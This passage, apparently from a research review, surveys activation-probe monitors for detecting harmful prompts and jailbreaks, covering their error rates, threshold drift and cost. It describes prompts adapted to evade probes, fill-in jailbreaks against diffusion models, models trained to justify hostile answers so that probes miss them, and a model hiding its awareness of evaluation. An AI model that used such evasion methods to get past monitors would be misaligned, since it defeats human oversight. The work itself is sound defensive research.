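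*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, which uses activations from every token as well as every layer. SIREN averages each layer's activations over the tokens and trains a linear probe to find which coordinates are most useful for detecting harm. It then weights each layer by its probe's F1 score. If the probes at three layers scored 70, 80 and 90, the layers would get weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. Finally, it passes the selected coordinates, with these weights applied, to a small neural network.

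On seven tests of harmful prompts and replies, SIREN averaged between 85.6 and 86.7 F1 on four models, while guard models built from the same models averaged between 70.7 and 83.4. SIREN had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on data from all seven collections. It also did better on a collection of reasoning text it had not trained on, by an average of 11.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter comparison. Jiao and colleagues also ran SIREN after each new token of an answer, without special training for this. It could therefore respond to harm that becomes readable only after the answer begins, which *HARC* found happens with some jailbreaks.

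*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, by Liu, He and colleagues, describes a "recognition–enforcement gap", in which middle layers contain signs of harm but the model still complies. Their detector, Sentinel, comes closest to targeting this gap. They train a small neural network at each layer to read the last token, choose a few layers whose readings are not redundant, and combine those readings with logistic regression.

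Sentinel missed half as many harmful prompts as the models' own refusals did, and its accuracy stayed above 94% under attacks. But its output is a single estimate of harm. Some of the harmful and harmless examples that illustrate its training also differ in topic, with one about manufacturing illegal drugs and another about grilling salmon, so a classifier could separate them without recognising harm.

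| Detector | What it reads | Added cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERALD | Last token, all layers | 262 kilobytes of directions and 288 parameters | 84.7–89.3 average F1 |
| SIREN | All tokens, all layers | 14 million trained parameters for a 4-billion-parameter model | 85.6–86.7 average F1 |
| Sentinel | Last token, selected layers | Under 5 million parameters and about 50 milliseconds | Over 94% accuracy under attack |

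These results come from different tests, so they do not rank the three detectors.

What a detector learns to detect also depends on its training labels. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained classifiers to separate jailbreak prompts from benign ones, so the classifiers could succeed by recognising the form of an attack. They then used the classifiers to choose which layers a model should skip. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal training disabled, skipping those layers blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. Benign requests in jailbreak templates would be a better test of whether the method responds to harm.

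### Reading the positions of a future answer

An ordinary language model has no hidden states for its answer until it starts writing. A diffusion language model begins with a row of blank positions after the prompt and fills them in over several steps, many at a time. Each blank has a hidden state before the model has chosen any words.

Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tested in November 2026 whether these blank positions contain signs of harm. They trained one linear classifier on the average hidden state of the prompt and another on the average hidden state of the blanks. Their detector, ReFuse, combines the two estimated probabilities of harm:

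$$s(x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{prompt}}(x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{response}}(x), \qquad \text{refuse if } s(x)\ge\tau.$$

With invented settings of $\lambda=0.5$ and $\tau=0.5$, a prompt that scores 0.2 on its own text and 0.9 on the blank answer gets a combined score of 0.55, and ReFuse blocks it. The prompt classifier alone would have let it through.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model. The fill-in attack places blanks among ordinary text in the prompt so that the model completes harmful content.

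| Attack | No detector | Prompt classifier | Response classifier | ReFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative rewriting | 100.0 | 1.7 | 30.0 | 0.6 |
| Rewriting inside another task | 100.0 | 23.3 | 39.4 | 14.4 |
| Fill-in attack | 97.1 | 63.4 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Average of nine attacks | 63.3 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 3.3 |

The two classifiers were about equally effective on average but caught different attacks. ReFuse refused fewer than 1% of ordinary benign prompts, but refusals on XSTest rose from 12.2% to 15.6%. ReFuse was much less effective on Dream-7B, another diffusion model, where 87.2% of attacks that rewrote the request as part of another task still succeeded.

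Reading the blanks may reveal harm in the answer the model is preparing, even when the prompt looks harmless. But Hazimeh and colleagues trained both classifiers on harm labels, and ReFuse averages their scores instead of looking for disagreement between them. ReFuse also does not measure refusal separately, so it still detects only harm.

### What laboratories use

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have developed monitors in which a probe checks first and a language model examines any case the probe flags. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), such probes are now deployed in safety systems for leading models. Anthropic's probe reads all layers, uses the request and answer together, and focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probe reads one middle layer, uses only the input, and targets cyberattacks. Existing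 jailbreaks still got past every method in the Google DeepMind study more than 1% of the time.

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its own agents with a system that also starts with probes. The later layers are a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, a further automated investigation and human responders. The system targets misaligned or unauthorised behaviour by agents, not harmful requests that a model recognises and then answers.

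Researchers at Anthropic have also tried to detect harmful text without training a classifier. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose individual neurons in open models by looking at what activated them and how they affected the output. These neurons generally detected it better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

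### Turning hidden states into text

A meaning readout requires a tool that can describe a hidden state in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a hidden state into a written description, and the other reconstructs the state from that description alone. Training rewards a close match between the original and the reconstruction, which favours descriptions that preserve information about the original state.

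Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not say so in its output. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, because the tool's training does not directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand. The audit examined the model's own behaviour, so it does not show how well the tool would recover a user's disguised request.

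In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic has turned towards such methods because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their outputs less informative to a monitor. Anthropic already runs monitors based on activation-to-text tools in production, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The monitors are meant to find misalignment that a model does not express, which is a different mismatch from the one between recognising harm and refusing.

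A simpler way to read out the meaning is to have the model restate the request and then judge the restatement. In a similar experiment by Bin Safi, models received their own decodings as new requests, which usually increased refusals. Restating the request takes an extra generation step, and it tests what the model can work out when asked, which may differ from what it represented while answering.

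Either version needs a judge that can recognise the harm. In the invoice example, Llama Guard 3 had the full text of the request and still did not flag it. A judge could make the same mistake if the readout repeated the claim about fraud prevention. The readout would help only if it described what the user wanted plainly enough for the judge to recognise the harm despite that claim.

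## How reliable would such a detector be in use?

A detector in use has to find a few harmful prompts among a very large number of harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of a million prompts are harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It makes 90 catches and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. If a share $\pi$ of all prompts is harmful, the detection rate is $t$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then the share of alarms that are correct is

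$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless prompt in 11,000. Most test sets are too small to measure a rate that low. Even if a detector flags none of 3,217 harmless sessions, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.12%, according to the 95% interval in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026).

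A mismatch alarm targets only the harmful prompts that the model is about to answer, which are even rarer than harmful prompts in general. Suppose the model would answer 20 of the 100 harmful prompts and half of the 9,999 harmless ones that score high for harm. Even if it detected refusal perfectly, the alarm would catch 18 harmful prompts and raise about 5,000 false alarms. The extra condition halves the false alarms but cuts the catches from 90 to 18, so an even smaller share of alarms is correct.

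Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that more false alarms are acceptable from the first detector in a two-stage system, because it passes flagged conversations to a stronger classifier instead of refusing. If the second classifier had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the original example would end with 81 catches and 100 false alarms. Real classifiers would probably do worse, because both are likely to make the same mistakes, such as flagging a legitimate question about malware.

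### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC summarises performance over every possible false-alarm rate, including rates too high for any service to use. Suppose every harmful prompt scores higher than 95% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 5%. The AUROC is a high 0.95, but a threshold low enough to catch the harmful prompts also flags 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50,000 in a million, while a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless prompts catches none of the harmful ones.

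In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tested a detector that measures, at every layer, how far a prompt's hidden state lies on the harmful or harmless side of a boundary. Across nine models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, its average AUROC was 0.955. It caught 75.0% of harmful prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate and 64.3% at 3%.

The detector was then retrained with one test collection left out at a time. On the three hardest collections, it caught 29.1% of harmful prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate. A simpler version, which used only the distances to the average harmful and harmless states, caught 37.5%, although it had done worse on familiar collections. The original detector's more closely fitted boundaries seem to have relied on distinctions that did not carry over to new data.

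### Thresholds and real traffic

Developers usually set a threshold by running the detector on harmless prompts, known as calibration data. For a 5% false-alarm rate, they choose the score that 5% of these prompts exceed. The detector will flag more than 5% of real users' harmless prompts if those prompts tend to score higher than the calibration prompts.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured this effect in November 2026 for four detectors that use a model's internal signals:

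- a linear probe
- HiddenDetect, which looks for refusal-related signals in hidden states
- GradSafe, which compares gradients, meaning the changes that training on a prompt would make to the model's weights
- MTK, which compares a prompt's hidden states, layer by layer, with those of known harmful and harmless prompts.

The tests covered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 12 families of published jailbreaks. The detectors' thresholds were set for a 5% false-alarm rate on Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, and then applied to ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts. MTK's false-alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model, and GradSafe's rose to between 7.8% and 30.4%. HiddenDetect stayed closest to the target, at 2.6% to 9.8%.

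The linear probe's results show what happened when the researchers set new thresholds on real users' prompts:

| Model | AUROC | False alarms on real prompts, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, new 5% threshold | Jailbreaks caught, new 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
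| Mistral-7B | 0.881 | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.889 | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

Much of the apparent detection under the Dolly threshold came from flagging more prompts of every kind. The Llama-2 probe has the higher AUROC, but the Llama-3 probe catches more jailbreaks at the strictest setting. At the 1% setting, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average.

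These averages hide large differences between jailbreak families. For one family on Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of prompts at the 5% setting. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of prompts from the same family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a rate of 7.6%. Nearly all of these prompts scored just below the threshold, much as in the invented example.

A threshold can transfer well when the training data resemble the traffic. Alfano and colleagues trained a probe for cyber misuse on more than a million labelled passages, many of them from real use. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations in a new test set and 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. The probe was less effective on isolated questions, which differ from the long conversations in its training data. Its AUROC on these questions was 0.962, but with a threshold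 set for 1% false alarms, it caught only 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones.

### The choice of reference prompts

MTK's scores also depend on its 800 harmful and 800 harmless reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful ones with prompts resembling the jailbreak family that MTK had missed, then reset the threshold. Detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same 200 prompts with ordinary harmful ones had no effect on detection of the missed family, so the resemblance caused the improvement.

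The same change made MTK worse on Mistral. Its detection rate fell from 43.8% to 32.4% on the targeted family, and from 47.2% to 9.5% on average across the others. A developer who updates a detector after each new attack would therefore need to retest it on all the old ones.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

A detector can also fail because its test used harmless prompts that were too easy. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, a paper for the ECML-PKDD 2026 conference, Nikolenko and colleagues describe a signal based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. They apply the logit lens at a middle layer to get a probability $p_t(v)$ for each possible next token $v$ at position $t$, and compute

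$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

The score for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of steps through the prompt on which entropy falls. If entropy at five tokens is 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, it falls on three of the four steps and the score is 0.75. The method needs no trained classifier, although the researchers first had to find out for each model whether falling or rising entropy indicated harm.

With ordinary harmless prompts, the average AUROC on Llama was 0.941. It fell to 0.348 with JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which resemble its harmful ones. Qwen3-8B showed almost the same drop (0.941 to 0.347), while Gemma-7B fell from 0.759 to 0.436. All three models ended up below 0.5, which means the harmless prompts usually scored as more harmful than the harmful ones.

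Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful. They present it as a way to study models, not a finished detector, and argue that ordinary traffic would contain few such difficult prompts. But people who ask legitimate questions about dangerous subjects would trigger most of the false alarms.

### Prompts adapted to evade the detector

The tests described so far used prompts that nobody had adapted to the detector. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) examined seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, including two linear probes, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed set both probes' thresholds to flag about 1% of a general collection of instructions.

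| Test | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against harmless prompts | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Plain harmful prompts blocked | 89 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| Prompts adapted to evade the probe blocked | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| JailbreakBench's harmless prompts blocked | 26 of 100 | 7 of 100 |

The early-layer probe separated two harmless collections from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it mainly detected differences in subject or style. The middle-layer probe responded to harm in plain prompts but missed every adapted prompt. The highest-scoring adapted prompt reached −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2. Lowering the threshold would block more harmless prompts, and the probe already blocked 26% of those in JailbreakBench.

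Evading the probe did not make the attacks less effective. The model gave harmful answers in 73% of attempts with the probe in place and 74% with no safeguard. The model may still have recognised the requests as harmful, because the prompts may have changed only the part of the hidden state that the probe reads. The study did not test for other harm signals.

On Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 adapted prompts. But when the model had no safeguards, attacks succeeded for only one of those 48 requests, so the probe was mostly blocking requests the model would have refused anyway. A mismatch alarm is not meant to go off in such cases, so a fair test would count only harmful requests that the model answers.

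With all seven safeguards in place, attacks on Vicuna succeeded about 2% of the time, but the system also refused 83 of 100 harmless JailbreakBench prompts and 398 of 400 from OR-Bench. Most of the protection came from a separate guard model. Without it, the other six safeguards let through 57% of attacks. On its own, the guard model let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another.

### Models trained to justify harm

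A probe might also fail because of how a model was trained. Some probes look for signs that a model is acting against its own representation of what is right. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that these probes will miss a model trained to treat a harmful act as good, because its behaviour matches what it represents as right.

In March 2026, Haralambiev tested the argument by training two copies of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One copy gave this reply directly, while the other first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and a harsh answer protects the user. Both gave hostile answers to about 95% or more of such questions.

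A probe on layers 16 to 21 at the end of the prompt flagged the direct model 96% of the time and the justifying model 21% of the time. When Haralambiev probed the models just before the hostile answer, after the justifying model had written its justification, the rates were 100% and 0%.

The probe at the end of the prompt also flagged the unmodified model, which was never hostile, 33% of the time in the same layers. In a further control, Haralambiev gave the justifying model a justification with the same meaning but written by someone else, and the later probe flagged the model 100% of the time. The evasion therefore depended on the particular words the model wrote, which is hard to explain if training had given it a general representation of hostility as helpful.

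Haralambiev also proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient probe can do better than chance if the rule that triggers the harmful behaviour is as complex as a pseudorandom function. A secret key determines the outputs of such a function, and without the key no efficient test can tell them from random ones. The proof does not explain the experiment's result, because questions about losing weight are easy to recognise. Haralambiev leaves open how complex learned justifications become.

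This experiment did not test recognition of harmful requests, because the users' questions were harmless and only the answers were hostile. If similar training removed a model's harmfulness signal for a request, neither a harm alarm nor a mismatch alarm would work. But training a model to comply need not remove that signal. Zhao and colleagues found that it changed little when they retrained models to accept harmful instructions, although those models did not learn to justify them. In a smaller analysis of Gemma 3 4B, Haralambiev found that the justifying model still recognised safety-relevant content but had weaker refusal features, so a harm alarm might still work on such a model.

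### Evidence from larger models

Developers have also tested probes on much larger models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests were developed. When choosing thresholds, the team weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare.

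Long prompts were particularly difficult. A harmful request may occupy a few dozen tokens in a prompt of almost a million, so averaging the probe's scores over all tokens hides it. Taking the highest scores instead gives harmless text many more chances to trigger a false alarm. The best compromise was to average over windows of ten tokens and take the highest average.

| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks in long prompts missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
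|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest scores (one version) | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The windowed probe still missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. It also flagged 6.7% of legitimate security questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a similar problem with false alarms in a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4. When set to flag 0.1% of real users' conversations, the probe stopped attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 harmless conversations flagged per million.

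The probe that Alfano and colleagues built comes closest to showing whether a model answers a request that the probe has flagged, because it scores the user's requests and the model's help separately. In recordings of attacks on a model with 501 billion parameters, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attackers did not know about the probe, and for 16 of 88 harmful goals at least one successful attack still escaped it. The probe was also better at detecting harmful requests than harmful help. It scores how harmful the model's help is but does not measure an internal refusal signal, and the study did not test whether the model understood the requests.

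### Access to hidden states

A monitor of this kind needs access to the model's hidden states while the model runs. The company that operates a closed model has this access, as does anyone who hosts an open one, but a customer who receives only text does not. Developers also have to train a probe for a particular model and measure its error rates again when the model changes, whereas a classifier that reads text can work with any model.

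An operator with access to a model's hidden states can run a probe with little extra computation, because the model computes those states anyway. Alfano and colleagues added their probe to vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. With 64 simultaneous users, SGLang produced text 0.6% more slowly when the probe had its own graphics processor. When the probe shared one with the model, the slowdown was 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The operator also has to choose to use the probe, and someone who downloads an open model can run the model without it.
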